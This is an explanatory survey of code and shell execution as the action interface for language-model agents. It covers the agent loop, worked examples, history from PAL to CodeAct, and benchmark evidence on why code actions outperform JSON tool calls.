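# Code execution and shell access as a universal action interface for language-model agents

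## What it means for a language model to act by writing code

A language model on its own produces only text. To tidy a folder, query a database or steer a robot, it needs other software to read that text and carry out the action. A language-model agent is a model that uses such software to work towards a goal in repeated steps. The agent's action interface is the form in which its outputs take effect on the world.

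Most agent designers write a list of tools in advance, such as searching the web, reading a file or sending a message. The model then makes a structured tool call by writing a tool's name and arguments, usually in JSON. In a code action, the model instead writes a program or command, an interpreter runs it, and the results or error messages return to the model as text. The code may be a Python program or a shell command. A shell is a text interface to an operating system through which a user can reach files, programs and the network.

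People who favour code actions often describe them as universal, since one tool that runs programs can replace many special-purpose tools. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls bash, the usual Linux shell, a "meta-tool" because a model can use it to install or write whatever other tools it needs. Agents score higher with code on a number of tests, but the reason is harder to establish because switching from structured calls to code changes several things at once.

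### The agent loop

The harness is the software that surrounds a model and supplies its prompt, its tools and its cycle of action and observation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool definitions, a note on the current folder and shell, and the user's request. The model responds with either a tool call or a final message to the user. If it responds with a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user without calling another tool.

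In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model's first action is the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the prompt, and the model can then plan an edit. A single request can lead to hundreds of such actions.

A language model acts by writing commands that another system executes. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) stress this in *From model to agent* when describing OpenAI's hosted shell, where the model proposes a command and the platform runs it in an isolated container. What a code action can achieve therefore depends on the machine that runs it, and the same line may succeed in one container and fail in another. The model learns the outcome only through text in its prompt, which has a maximum length, so a command that prints too much leaves less room for other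 material. Xu and colleagues deal with this by letting the model cap each command's output; the platform keeps the beginning and the end and cuts the middle.

A code action can also be a structured call. Codex's shell, for example, is an entry in the JSON list of tools, with fields for the command, the folder and a time limit. In Bolin's example, the same list contains a weather tool that takes a latitude and a longitude and can only return a forecast. The shell is more general because its command field accepts an entire program.

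### One task, three ways

Suppose a folder named `logs` holds seven text files, one for each day of the week, and a user wants to know which file has the most lines containing the word ERROR. An agent whose tools can list and read files begins with this call:

```json
{"name": "list_files", "arguments": {"folder": "logs"}}
```

Once the names have come back, it asks for the contents:

```json
{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "logs/monday.txt"}}
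```

The model then makes six more calls like the last one. Many harnesses accept several calls in one response, so this need not take six more rounds. But all seven files end up in the prompt, and the model has to count the lines by reading them.

An agent with a Python interpreter can do the whole job in one action:

```python
from pathlib import Path

counts = {}
for path in Path("logs").glob("*.txt"):
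    counts[path.name] = sum("ERROR" in line for line in path.open())

worst = max(counts, key=counts.get)
print(worst, counts[worst])
```

With a shell, one line is enough:

```bash
grep -c ERROR logs/*.txt | sort -t: -k2 -nr | head -n 1
```

Here `grep` counts the matching lines in each file, the vertical bar passes its output to `sort`, which puts the largest count first, and `head` keeps only the first line. In both the Python and shell versions, the model receives only a file name and a number.

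The comparison is a little unfair to structured calls, because a designer who had foreseen the question could have supplied a tool that counts matching lines, and the agent would then have finished about as quickly. But the next question, such as which day had the most errors before six in the morning, might well require a new tool, while an agent that writes code only has to add one condition to its program. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* makes the same point with a large table from which the model needs a single column. A tool with a built-in filter could leave out the other columns, but its designer would have to decide in advance what the model will need.

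*Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) describes a hybrid called *programmatic tool calling*, in which the model writes a program that can call the tools on a fixed list as ordinary functions but has no shell. For the log files, the model would write a Python loop around `read_file`. The agent gains loops and variables but can still act only through the listed tools. In *Code Mode*, a version from the software company Cloudflare, the model receives a single tool for running code, and the other tools become functions that the code can call.

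### What carries over from one action to the next

Much of the convenience of code depends on whether a program can use what an earlier one left behind, and products differ in how much they keep. The code interpreter in OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* kept one Python session alive throughout a conversation, so a table loaded in one action was still in memory for the next. In the setup described in Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the developer's application keeps a single bash process running. The current folder, files and environment variables (named settings that programs consult) carry over between commands, but a restart clears the folder setting, the variables and any running processes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps less between commands. According to Anthropic, it runs each shell command in its own process, and environment variables don't carry over. A change of folder persists only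 if the command succeeds and ends inside the permitted folders. Otherwise the harness returns to the project folder and adds a line to the output saying so.

In the log example, if the interpreter still holds `counts`, the agent can answer a follow-up question about the quietest day with one short expression. If the Python process has exited, the agent must read all seven files again, unless its program saved the counts to disk. A live session also helps when a long program fails near its end, because the earlier results are still available and the model can repair the failing step alone. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) kept the interpreter's state between calls because, they argue, the saving in round trips collapses without it. They did not measure this effect separately.

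Structured calls also leave lasting effects, such as a sent message, but an agent limited to them usually has nowhere except the prompt to keep intermediate values. With a file system or a live session, the model can keep those values outside the prompt and print only the part it needs. For spreadsheets, Xu and colleagues recommend putting the data in a small database, describing the columns to the model, and letting it query the rows that matter. *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), lists this persistence among the properties that make code suitable for agents, along with the fact that a machine can execute it and that its intermediate steps leave traces for inspection. The drawback of persistence is that the model has to keep track of state it cannot see, and it cannot tell a variable left over from an abandoned attempt from a current one until a program prints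 it.

### A short history

The practice began with programs that changed nothing outside themselves. In 2022, language models could often break a school arithmetic problem into the right steps but then get the sums wrong. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had the model write the steps as Python and left the arithmetic to the interpreter. In one of its problems, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and takes 6 back from a shop. The model answered 62 when it reasoned in prose, while a program that names each quantity and combines them returns the correct answer, 74. On GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, OpenAI's Codex (an earlier code-writing model, not the present agent of the same name) solved 72.0 percent with programs and 65.6 percent by reasoning in prose. The program ran once, after the model had finished writing, so there was no loop yet.

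In the same year, Liang, Huang and colleagues applied the idea to robots at Google in *Code as Policies* (2022). They gave the model a few example commands with matching code, and a set of primitives, which are ready-made functions such as one that detects a named object and one that sets the robot's velocity. When given an instruction to move right until an apple came into view, the model wrote a loop that kept the robot moving until the detector found one. In earlier systems, the model wrote a list of steps, and each step had to match a skill the robot already had. If nobody had trained a skill for moving an object slightly to the right, the plan failed at that step. A program could instead read the gripper's position, add ten centimetres and move there.

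OpenAI brought code execution to a mass audience in 2023. It released ChatGPT's code interpreter as an alpha version in March and opened it to subscribers in July, mainly for data analysis, charts, mathematics and file editing (Datanami, *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter*, 2023). Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs and storing those that work, appeared the same year.

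*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name CodeAct for an approach in which the model takes every action on its environment by writing Python, then reads the output or error message. Wang, Chen and colleagues argued that the earlier robot and game systems relied on hand-written prompts and fixed primitives, and had trouble adjusting to what happened after a program ran. A CodeAct model can also import published software packages, so designers don't have to build a tool for each purpose. Success rates were up to 20 percentage points higher than with actions written as JSON or as text in a fixed format.

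Many of today's coding agents centre on the shell. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. On Mac and Linux, Claude Code no longer gives its model dedicated file-search tools by default, so the model uses the standard shell commands `find` and `grep`. The change has gone less far outside programming. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) describes JSON calls as still the dominant interface in deployed agents, but its evidence is the design of production memory systems, with one named example, and it offers no survey of what companies run.

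### Three meanings of "universal"

The word "universal" covers three easily confused claims about code. One, from the theory of computation, is that any language with conditions, unlimited loops and enough memory can express every computation that any computer can carry out. Both Python and bash qualify. This doesn't guarantee that a model will find the right program, or that the program will finish in a reasonable time. Computational universality also doesn't sharply separate code from structured calls, since an agent with a plain list of tools can work through a loop by making one call after another and keeping the running total in its prompt. This is slower and more error-prone than running code, and the agent has to stop when the prompt is full.

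Reach, the ability to observe or change a particular system, is separate from the ability to compute. ChatGPT's 2023 interpreter could sort a million numbers but could not look up an exchange rate, because OpenAI had blocked its internet access for safety. Without uploaded files, it could still compute anything computable but would have no outside system to observe or change. Liang and colleagues deliberately built a similar system, which rejected any program that contained an import statement or tried to run further code from text, so generated programs could call only the functions on the designers' list. Conversely, a structured tool that transfers money reaches a bank but computes nothing.

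What an agent can do depends more on its connections and permissions than on the language it writes in. Xu and colleagues write that a shell has many more uses than an interpreter limited to Python, such as running programs in Go or Java or starting a web server. In ordinary coding work, though, the two overlap almost entirely. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) examined 100 Python actions by coding agents and found that a shell-only agent could have performed the same operation in 97 cases. The other three were broken code whose purpose was unclear. Shells also have limits, and the one described in Anthropic's documentation cannot operate graphical programs or commands that wait for typed input. Fu and colleagues point out that perception, the physical state of the world and human intentions are not code, although code can process a camera image or a written request once something else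 has supplied it.

The remaining, practical claim is that a given model with a code interface will complete whatever tasks people set it, at a tolerable cost. No theorem addresses this, and whether it is true depends on the model. When Cheng and colleagues gave seven models a virtual computer for non-programming tasks, most improved in most subjects, but the smallest, Qwen3-4B, did worse in four of the six subjects, and its mathematics score fell from 46.0 to 32.5 percent.

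### The question of credit

When an agent does better with code, the improvement can come from the expressiveness of the interface, the model's programming knowledge, or the execution of the program. Expressiveness is what an agent can specify in one action, including loops, conditions and the passing of one result into the next call. It doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Programming knowledge is what the model learned in training about languages, libraries, idioms and debugging, which it can apply to any interface that resembles what it was trained on. Execution helps because a machine runs the program exactly as written, and the program can call software that other people have spent decades writing and correcting.

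All of these apply to the single shell line that searches the log files. The line is expressive because it covers seven files and ranks them in one action. The model used its programming knowledge to write it without a manual, including the option that makes `sort` compare numbers instead of letters. The counting was done by `grep`, a decades-old program that stays reliable on long files. If the agent had answered correctly with the shell and wrongly with structured calls, the two scores alone would not show which of these had made the difference.

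Wang and colleagues designed their experiments partly to separate the sources of code's advantage. In one experiment, each action could contain only a single call to a single tool, written as Python, JSON or text. This ablation removed loops and variables, so any remaining advantage for Python should reflect the model's familiarity with code. In the other, the model could write full programs for tasks that need several tools. Full programs restore loops and variables, but they also let the interpreter do arithmetic and text processing that the model would otherwise do without running code, so a gain in this experiment could come from expressiveness, execution or both.

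Training also complicates the comparison. Xu and colleagues note that OpenAI has trained its models from GPT-5.2 onward to propose shell commands, and Anthropic builds the format of its bash tool into the model. Wang and colleagues suspected that some commercial models had received special training in the competing format, JSON calls. A test that swaps one interface for another may therefore measure how much practice each model has had with each format.

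These explanations lead to different predictions. If the gain comes from the expressiveness of code, a model should do almost as well with a newly invented language that has loops and variables as with Python, once it has read the manual. If the gain comes from the model's knowledge of programming, most of the gain should disappear with the new language. If it comes from execution, it should shrink when an agent that uses structured calls gets a good calculator and a good search tool. The interface and the knowledge may also be of little use without each other, since a model that can't write a correct loop doesn't benefit from being allowed to use one, and a model fluent in Python can't apply that skill through an interface that accepts one call at a time.

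## The case that the interface brings the gain

A structured call specifies one step, while a program can specify a whole procedure. People who credit the interface think this difference explains most of code's advantage, and that knowing Python matters only because the model has to write the program. Wang and colleagues make the argument in terms of control flow, the order in which steps run, and data flow, the passing of results between them. A model with a list of tools has to decide on every repetition and copy every value itself, but when it writes a program, the interpreter does that work.

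### Loops, conditions and variables

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives an office example. A manager wants to know which of 20 engineers overspent their travel budgets in the third quarter. The agent has one tool that lists a team, one that returns a person's expenses and one that looks up the budget for a grade of employee. With single calls, it fetches 20 sets of expenses, each 50 to 100 lines long, and has to add up some 2,000 lines by reading them. Anthropic has the model write a program instead, which in shortened form looks like this:

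```python
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    spent = sum(e["amount"] for e in get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3"))
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if spent > limit:
        print(person["name"], spent, limit)
```

The loop goes through all 20 people, the variables store each person's total, and the condition selects those who overspent. The model gets back two or three names. Part of the benefit comes from execution, since the interpreter also does the sums, but the interface lets the model specify the whole task in one action.

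Structured calls can recover some of this when the harness accepts several in one response. But such a batch can't contain a condition, and no call in it can use another's result. Large batches can also be incomplete. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out calls when a task needed more than about 70 at once, while the programs it wrote still covered all 100.

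Models may also batch very few tool calls when each step depends on the last. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compared code with tool calls for robots controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Of 18,585 model responses in the tool-calling runs, only 45 combined two physical actions. A grasp usually depends on whether the move before it worked, which a program can check as it runs but a batch of tool calls cannot. The programs averaged 2.1 moves, grasps and similar actions each, compared with 0.65 per response in the tool-calling runs.

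Data flow also determines how fast the prompt grows. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProgAgent*, write its length after T turns of single calls as

L(T) = L(0) + Σ (length of call + length of full result),

where the sum runs over the turns. For an agent that writes programs, each term becomes the length of the program plus whatever the program prints.

The cost grows faster than the prompt, because the model processes the whole prompt again at every turn. Suppose the instructions take up 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and each of twelve tool calls adds 1,000 more. Including the turn for the final answer, the model processes thirteen prompts that grow from 5,000 to 17,000 tokens, 143,000 in all. If a 400-token program makes the same twelve calls and prints 100 tokens, the model processes only two prompts, totaling 10,500 tokens. Caching makes the repeated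 text cheaper, but the text still takes up room in the prompt.

### Twelve turns at 98 percent

Fewer turns also give the model fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task needs twelve correct turns, and the model gets each one right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will fail the task about 22 percent of the time (1 − 0.98¹²), or 38 percent if the task needs 24 turns. If the model could do the same task with one program, and got that program right 98 percent of the time, it would fail 2 percent of the time.

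This comparison assumes that a program is no harder to write than a single call. That is roughly true when the twelve calls are alike, because a loop reduces them to one decision. If the model also has to choose the list and the condition, there are perhaps three decisions, and the success rate is still 94 percent (0.98³). If the task needs twelve different calls, the program contains twelve separate decisions. A model that gets each of them right 98 percent of the time writes a correct program 78 percent of the time, so the program no longer has an advantage over separate calls.

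A script can also fail as a whole, since a single syntax error prevents all twelve calls from running. If the script crashes at the seventh call, the first six have already taken effect, and running a corrected version from the start may send six messages twice. Anthropic recommends calling tools from programs when the operations are safe to repeat.

Mistakes in the plan are harder to catch, since they may produce no error message. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, compared agents that write programs with agents that make single calls, on tasks that used one, two or three outside services. Scores were similar on most tasks, but programs did worse on some tasks with three services. The usual cause was a fault in the overall plan, such as a missing branch. An agent making single calls could sometimes recover from such a fault by looking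 at the result and trying something else.

A program can also keep running after a tool fails and process the error message as if it were ordinary data. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this by switching off the part of their harness that turns a tool's error report into a Python exception. Their 14-billion-parameter model's score on LOCA-bench, which tests agents with growing amounts of data, fell from 38.3 to 34.5 percent.

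A compromise is for the model to write shorter programs and check the output more often. The prompt for one deployed version of Wang and colleagues' agent includes instructions to attempt fewer things at a time and not to put too much code in one block. This loses some of the reduction in turns.

The assumption of independent turns is doubtful too. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested models on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks and on the same tasks one by one. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of the single tasks. If failures were independent, it would pass about 35 percent of 20-task chains, but it passed 72.7 percent. Some of the difference comes from lenient grading, because a chain is graded only on its last task and the earlier checks that task depends on. But a model that completes the early tasks in a chain also tends to complete the rest. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and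 colleagues, 2025) found an effect in the other direction, with models making more mistakes once their prompt contains their own earlier ones. Letting the model reason before it answers reduces this effect.

The calculation also leaves out repair. If the agent in the example immediately notices and corrects half its mistakes, its chance of getting through twelve turns rises from 78 to 89 percent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent that can go off course at any turn and then either recover or fail permanently. In that model, the agent's chance of surviving a long run depends mainly on its recovery rate. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0 percent of tasks when they recovered from every error and 20.6 percent when they recovered from none. Recovery may not explain the whole difference, because errors are probably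 easier to fix in easier tasks.

The model's ability to recover from errors complicates the case for programs. A model has fewer chances to go wrong when it writes a program, but making calls one at a time lets it see every result, which helps it notice when something is wrong. Arithmetic alone can't show which effect is larger.

### The composition experiment of 2024

Wang and colleagues used M3ToolEval to test whether the interface brings the gain. It is a set of 82 hand-written tasks that typically need several calls to several tools. The tasks cover web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing, each with its own tools. In one task, the model has to find the current price of a "Legendary Wand" on a website, using tools that click links, scroll and calculate.

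Seventeen models attempted the tasks with actions written in Python, in JSON and in text with a fixed format. The JSON and text prompts allowed one tool at a time, while the Python prompt allowed loops and conditions. At each turn, the model could either act or propose an answer, and a run ended with a correct answer or after ten turns. None of the prompts included a worked example.

| Model | Solved with code (%) | Solved with JSON (%) | Solved with text (%) | Average turns, code | Average turns, JSON |
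|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106-preview) | 74.4 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Claude 2 | 54.9 | 39.0 | 29.3 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 51.2 | 26.8 | 20.7 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7 | 31.7 | 24.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Lemur 70B | 13.4 | 15.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |

GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, solved 61 of the 82 tasks with code, 44 with text and 43 with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns on average with code. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the widest gap, scoring 24.4 points higher with code than with JSON. Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to control flow and data flow, partly because code's lead was smaller in their test with one call per action.

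Code was the best or joint best format for 12 of the 17 models, but that count includes two three-way ties, one of them at zero. The other five did better with JSON or text. Most of these were weak models, with differences of no more than three tasks, but Claude Instant 1 solved 17 tasks with code and 26 with JSON. If the interface alone produced the gain, this model should have benefited too, because it could use the same loops and variables as the others. Newer small models can also do worse with code. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on a set of tool-use tasks called MCP-Atlas before training it themselves, and it scored 12.4 percent with single calls and 3.8 percent with programs.

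The rules of M3ToolEval also favoured code. Proposing an answer took up a turn, so an agent using JSON could make at most nine calls before its last chance to answer, and it could not complete any task that needed more. A wrong answer did not end the run, so an agent that finished its tool use in three turns had seven left to try answers, while one that needed eight had two. The one-tool rule excluded the batches of calls that many harnesses now accept. The gap for GPT-4 would probably have been smaller with more turns, a single allowed answer and batched calls, though the published results aren't enough to estimate by how much.

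### Code execution with the Model Context Protocol

A new argument for code arose as agents acquired more tools. In November 2024, Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. A program called an MCP server gives any agent that follows the standard access to the tools of a service such as Google Drive or Slack, along with descriptions of how to call them. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, describes two ways that using these tools fills the prompt.

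Most MCP harnesses load tool descriptions into the model's context before the work starts. In an example setup from Anthropic, the descriptions of 58 tools from five servers take up about 55,000 tokens.

The other problem is that tool results pass through the model. To copy the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from Google Drive to a customer's record in Salesforce, the model reads the transcript as the result of one call and then writes it out again as an argument of the next. Anthropic estimates that this can take up to 50,000 extra tokens and adds that models may make mistakes when they copy long documents. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, a blog note on the proposal, calls this the subtler problem, since developers had already widely discussed the tool descriptions.

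Anthropic's proposal is to present each tool as a function in a file, with one folder per server. The agent lists the folders, opens the files it needs and writes a program that calls the functions. In outline, the program for the transcript is two lines long:

```python
notes = get_document("sales-meeting")
update_record("customer-42", notes=notes)
```

The transcript stays in the variable `notes` and never enters the prompt.

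Anthropic reports that the approach cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000, or by 98.7 percent. This saving comes from loading only the tool descriptions that a task needs, rather than from running code, and an agent can do the same with structured calls. Anthropic released a feature for this later the same month. The model searches a catalogue of tools, the harness loads the matching descriptions, and the model calls those tools in the usual way. In Anthropic's example, this reduces the starting prompt from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Calling tools from code brought a smaller saving, lowering average token use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297, or by 37 percent.

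These numbers measure cost, which can be low even when the agent fails. *Code execution with MCP* gives no success rates, and Yang and colleagues point out that neither it nor Cloudflare's posts on Code Mode report results on a coding benchmark. Anthropic's later post includes some accuracy figures from internal tests. Calling tools from code raised the score from 25.6 to 28.5 percent on a test of knowledge retrieval and from 46.5 to 51.2 percent on another benchmark. Letting the model search for tools, without writing programs, raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49 to 74 percent and Opus 4.5's from 79.5 to 88.1 percent on tests with large tool libraries. The tests differ, so these gains aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an agent with hundreds of tools may benefit a good deal from a shorter list before it writes any code.

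### What an agent can do with enough turns

The main objection to crediting the interface is that an agent restricted to single calls can still work through loops and conditions one call at a time. With the same tools and enough turns, it can often reach the same end state. A more expressive interface would then affect how efficiently and reliably the agent finishes tasks more than which tasks it can finish.

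Comparisons from 2026 partly support this. Felendler and colleagues found that programs replaced dozens of turns with one or two runs, with about the same quality of work. *Is Bash All You Need?* reports lower token use and similar or slightly better quality when programs call a fixed list of tools.

Some tasks, however, don't allow time for enough turns. Each turn takes the model between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds. A robot looking for an apple can move a little, stop, and wait for the model to inspect the view, and it will eventually reach the apple if the apple stays still. If the apple is rolling away, a loop that checks the camera continuously may catch it when a series of single calls would not.

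Prompt length also limits how many tool descriptions a model can be given. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) gave a Qwen model the same ten tasks with 42, 200 and 2,000 tools available. Using single calls with every description in the prompt, the model solved nine tasks with 42 tools, eight with 200 and none with 2,000, because 2,000 descriptions did not fit. Using programs and a function for finding tools, it solved ten, ten and nine. Rai did not test single calls with a shortened list at 2,000 tools, so the gain at that size may have come more from the search function than from the programs.

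Li and colleagues provide better evidence on data flow, because their tasks have only about six tools each and the amount of data varies. They built every task in four sizes with the same instructions, logic and tools, but each size has roughly twice as much data as the one before. The average database grew from 99 to 711 kilobytes. DeepSeek V4 Pro had eight attempts at each task. When it made single tool calls, the share of tasks it solved at least once fell from 95 percent at the smallest size to 42 percent at the largest. When it wrote programs, the share stayed above 90 percent at every size.

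The choice of tasks favours programs. Li and colleagues designed the tasks to suit them and kept a task only if DeepSeek V4 Pro had solved it with a program in at least one of eight trial runs at every size, so a high score for programs was nearly guaranteed. The filter ignored results from single calls, so it can't easily explain why their score fell by more than half as the data grew. An agent using single calls might have solved the larger versions too if it had unlimited turns and an unlimited prompt, but within the limits of real models, many of those tasks went unsolved in all eight attempts.

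## The case that the model's programming knowledge brings the gain

Claude Instant 1 scored better with JSON than with code, which suggests that the benefit of a code interface depends on how well the model can write programs for it. Some people go further and argue that models do better with code mainly because they learned to program long before anyone taught them to call tools.

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict text that includes code from millions of projects. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that the same data usually contain almost no records of agents at work, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes natural examples of tool use as scarce. On this view, a model has had much more practice writing Python than writing tool calls, which it learns mainly in a later, shorter stage of training.

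### What a model knows when it can program

Suppose a shop keeps this year's orders in a file, with some entered twice, and the owner asks which month brought in the most money. An agent might write:

```python
import pandas as pd

orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv").drop_duplicates("order_id")
orders["date"] = pd.to_datetime(orders["date"], dayfirst=True)
monthly = orders.groupby(orders["date"].dt.month)["amount"].sum()
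print(monthly.idxmax(), monthly.max())
```

The model needs to know Python's syntax to write this program, since one missing bracket stops the whole thing from running. It also needs to know pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, because the prompt doesn't explain that `drop_duplicates` accepts a column name, or that `idxmax` returns the month with the largest total while `max` returns the total. With a list of tools, the designer has to put such explanations in the prompt.

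Programmers often write code that groups rows and adds up each group, so the model can recall this solution instead of working out a method. Splitting the task into steps is a separate skill. The program has to remove the duplicates before it adds up the groups, because a program that removed them afterwards would run without an error and print the wrong total.

The model may also have to read an error. Suppose its first draft left out `dayfirst=True`. If the first order is dated 03/02/2026, pandas reads the month first and raises an error at 14/02/2026. The error message contains that date and the format pandas tried to match. A model that has seen many such messages can work out that the shop writes the day first and add the missing argument.

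Only some programming knowledge favours code over structured calls. A model that is good at splitting up tasks can do so with any interface, and JSON tools also return error messages that it can use. But knowing pandas helps little if an agent can only call tools from a fixed list. So evidence that programming knowledge makes a better agent doesn't yet explain why the same agent does better with code than with structured calls.

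### Cloudflare's argument from training data

Kenton Varda and Sunil Pai made this argument in the 2025 Cloudflare post that introduced Code Mode. A model marks the beginning and end of a tool call with special tokens that don't occur in ordinary text, so they are absent from its pretraining data. Its developers have to teach it to use them with made-up examples. Varda and Pai compare asking a model to use tool calls to asking Shakespeare to write a play in Mandarin after a month of lessons.

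Varda and Pai also point to tool design. Developers who connect a service to agents through MCP are told to offer a simplified set of functions, because models struggle with long or complicated tool lists. But when the same models write code, they seem to cope with the full set of functions the service offers human programmers. Varda and Pai conclude that the difference comes from what the models were trained on.

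Cloudflare had a commercial interest in Code Mode, which needs a safe place to run the programs that a model writes. Its post advertises Cloudflare's own sandbox, then in closed beta, as faster and cheaper than the alternatives. Cloudflare reports that agents handled more tools, and more complex ones, when they wrote TypeScript, but gives no success rates. It also credits code with passing results from one call to the next, which is an advantage of the interface rather than of the model's programming knowledge. In a later post, Cloudflare describes Code Mode as a technique it first introduced to save space in the prompt, although the 2025 version still loaded every function description.

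Part of the argument is also out of date, because it assumes that models get little training on agent-related material. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reports that the developers of several leading coding models, including Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5, now follow pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which uses hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and material related to agents.

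JSON is also familiar to a model that has been trained on a lot of code. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) points out that JSON's brackets, quotes and colons are among the most frequent patterns in code collections, which also contain JSON files. According to the paper, training on code teaches small models how to write a well-formed call but not when to make one. A model that had spent 65 percent of its training on structured text would readily open a bracketed object in any context, whether or not the request needed a tool.

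### One call at a time

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity more directly in their single-call experiment, using tasks from the benchmark introduced in *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). A request to set an alarm might become the Python call `add_alarm(time="07:00")` or its equivalent in JSON or text. The test software runs the call and compares the result with that of the correct call. Because a single call uses no loops or variables, any advantage for Python can come only from the model's familiarity with it.

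| Model | Correct with code (%) | Correct with JSON (%) | Correct with text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open models** | | | |
| CodeLlama 7B | 12.5 | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 11.8 | 7.8 | 14.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 17.3 | 12.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.8 | 11.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 38.1 | 8.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 35.6 | 14.3 | 37.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Lemur 70B | 58.6 | 46.6 | 56.1 |
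| **Closed models** | | | |
| Claude 2 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 70.4 | 73.2 | 71.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.2 | 59.6 | 57.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 74.4 | 73.9 | 73.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 75.4 | 78.4 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 75.4 | 82.0 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4 (1106-preview) | 76.7 | 82.7 | 73.4 |

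All eight open-weight models did better with code than with JSON, by an average of 11 points. The Llama 2 models had the widest gaps, up to 30 points. Only four of the nine closed models did better with code, and both versions of GPT-4 scored at least six points higher with JSON.

Wang and colleagues base their suspicion about special training in JSON calls on this contrast. They could not check it, but the OpenAI models' results fit it fairly well. The old text-davinci-002 did almost ten points better with code, while the newest GPT-4 did six points better with JSON. The two Claude models, which were much weaker with JSON, may have had less of this training.

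The results in the text column are harder to reconcile with the idea that models act best in code. On average, the open models did as well with text as with Python, though they had presumably seen far more Python than this particular text format. Text was the best format for four of the eight. For these models, the results seem to reflect difficulty with JSON more than an advantage from code.

The CodeLlama results don't fit the idea well either. Meta made these models by training Llama 2 further on code, yet the 13B version made 11.8 percent of calls correctly in Python, compared with 38.1 percent for the Llama 2 chat model of the same size. The two models were also trained differently to follow instructions, which may explain the gap. Lemur 70B, which its developers made by training Llama 2 70B further on code and ordinary text, did much better than the Llama 2 70B chat model, but its lead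 was larger with JSON (32 points) than with Python (23 points).

This experiment tests only a small part of programming knowledge. Writing one function call requires some syntax, but no loops, libraries, common solutions or debugging. The rest of what a model knows about programming could still contribute a lot, even if Python's advantage here is small.

### More code in training

If learning to program also teaches a model to split up tasks and follow steps in order, training on more code should help with tasks that involve no code. Several older studies found that it did. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) compared existing models and estimated that reasoning in ordinary language benefits most when code makes up 15 to 25 percent of the training data. But the models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can suggest a good proportion of code but cannot isolate its effect.

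In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment. They assembled about 10 trillion tokens of training text and trained models from scratch with and without standalone programs, replacing the programs with more of the other text to keep the total the same. The models trained with programs were much better at programming but scored 14.38 percent lower on mathematics tests on average than the models trained without them. The loss was large on hard problems (47.16 percent on OlympiadBench, a set of competition questions) and absent on the school arithmetic of GSM8K. Scores on two tests of everyday reasoning fell by a little over 2 percent.

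Zhao and colleagues attribute the opposite findings of earlier studies to what those studies counted as code. One well-known study included Markdown and HTML, which contain a lot of ordinary writing. Zhao and colleagues kept pages that mix code with explanations in both versions of their data and removed only the bare programs. They think the benefit in earlier work came largely from such mixed pages, which show the reasoning as well as the result.

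A further experiment supports this. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell code from other text, then used it to pick out texts laid out in clear steps from their mathematics data. When these texts replaced part of the ordinary mathematics data, average mathematics scores rose by 17.56 percent and programming scores fell by only about 1 percent. The models had gained from the orderly layout without reading more code.

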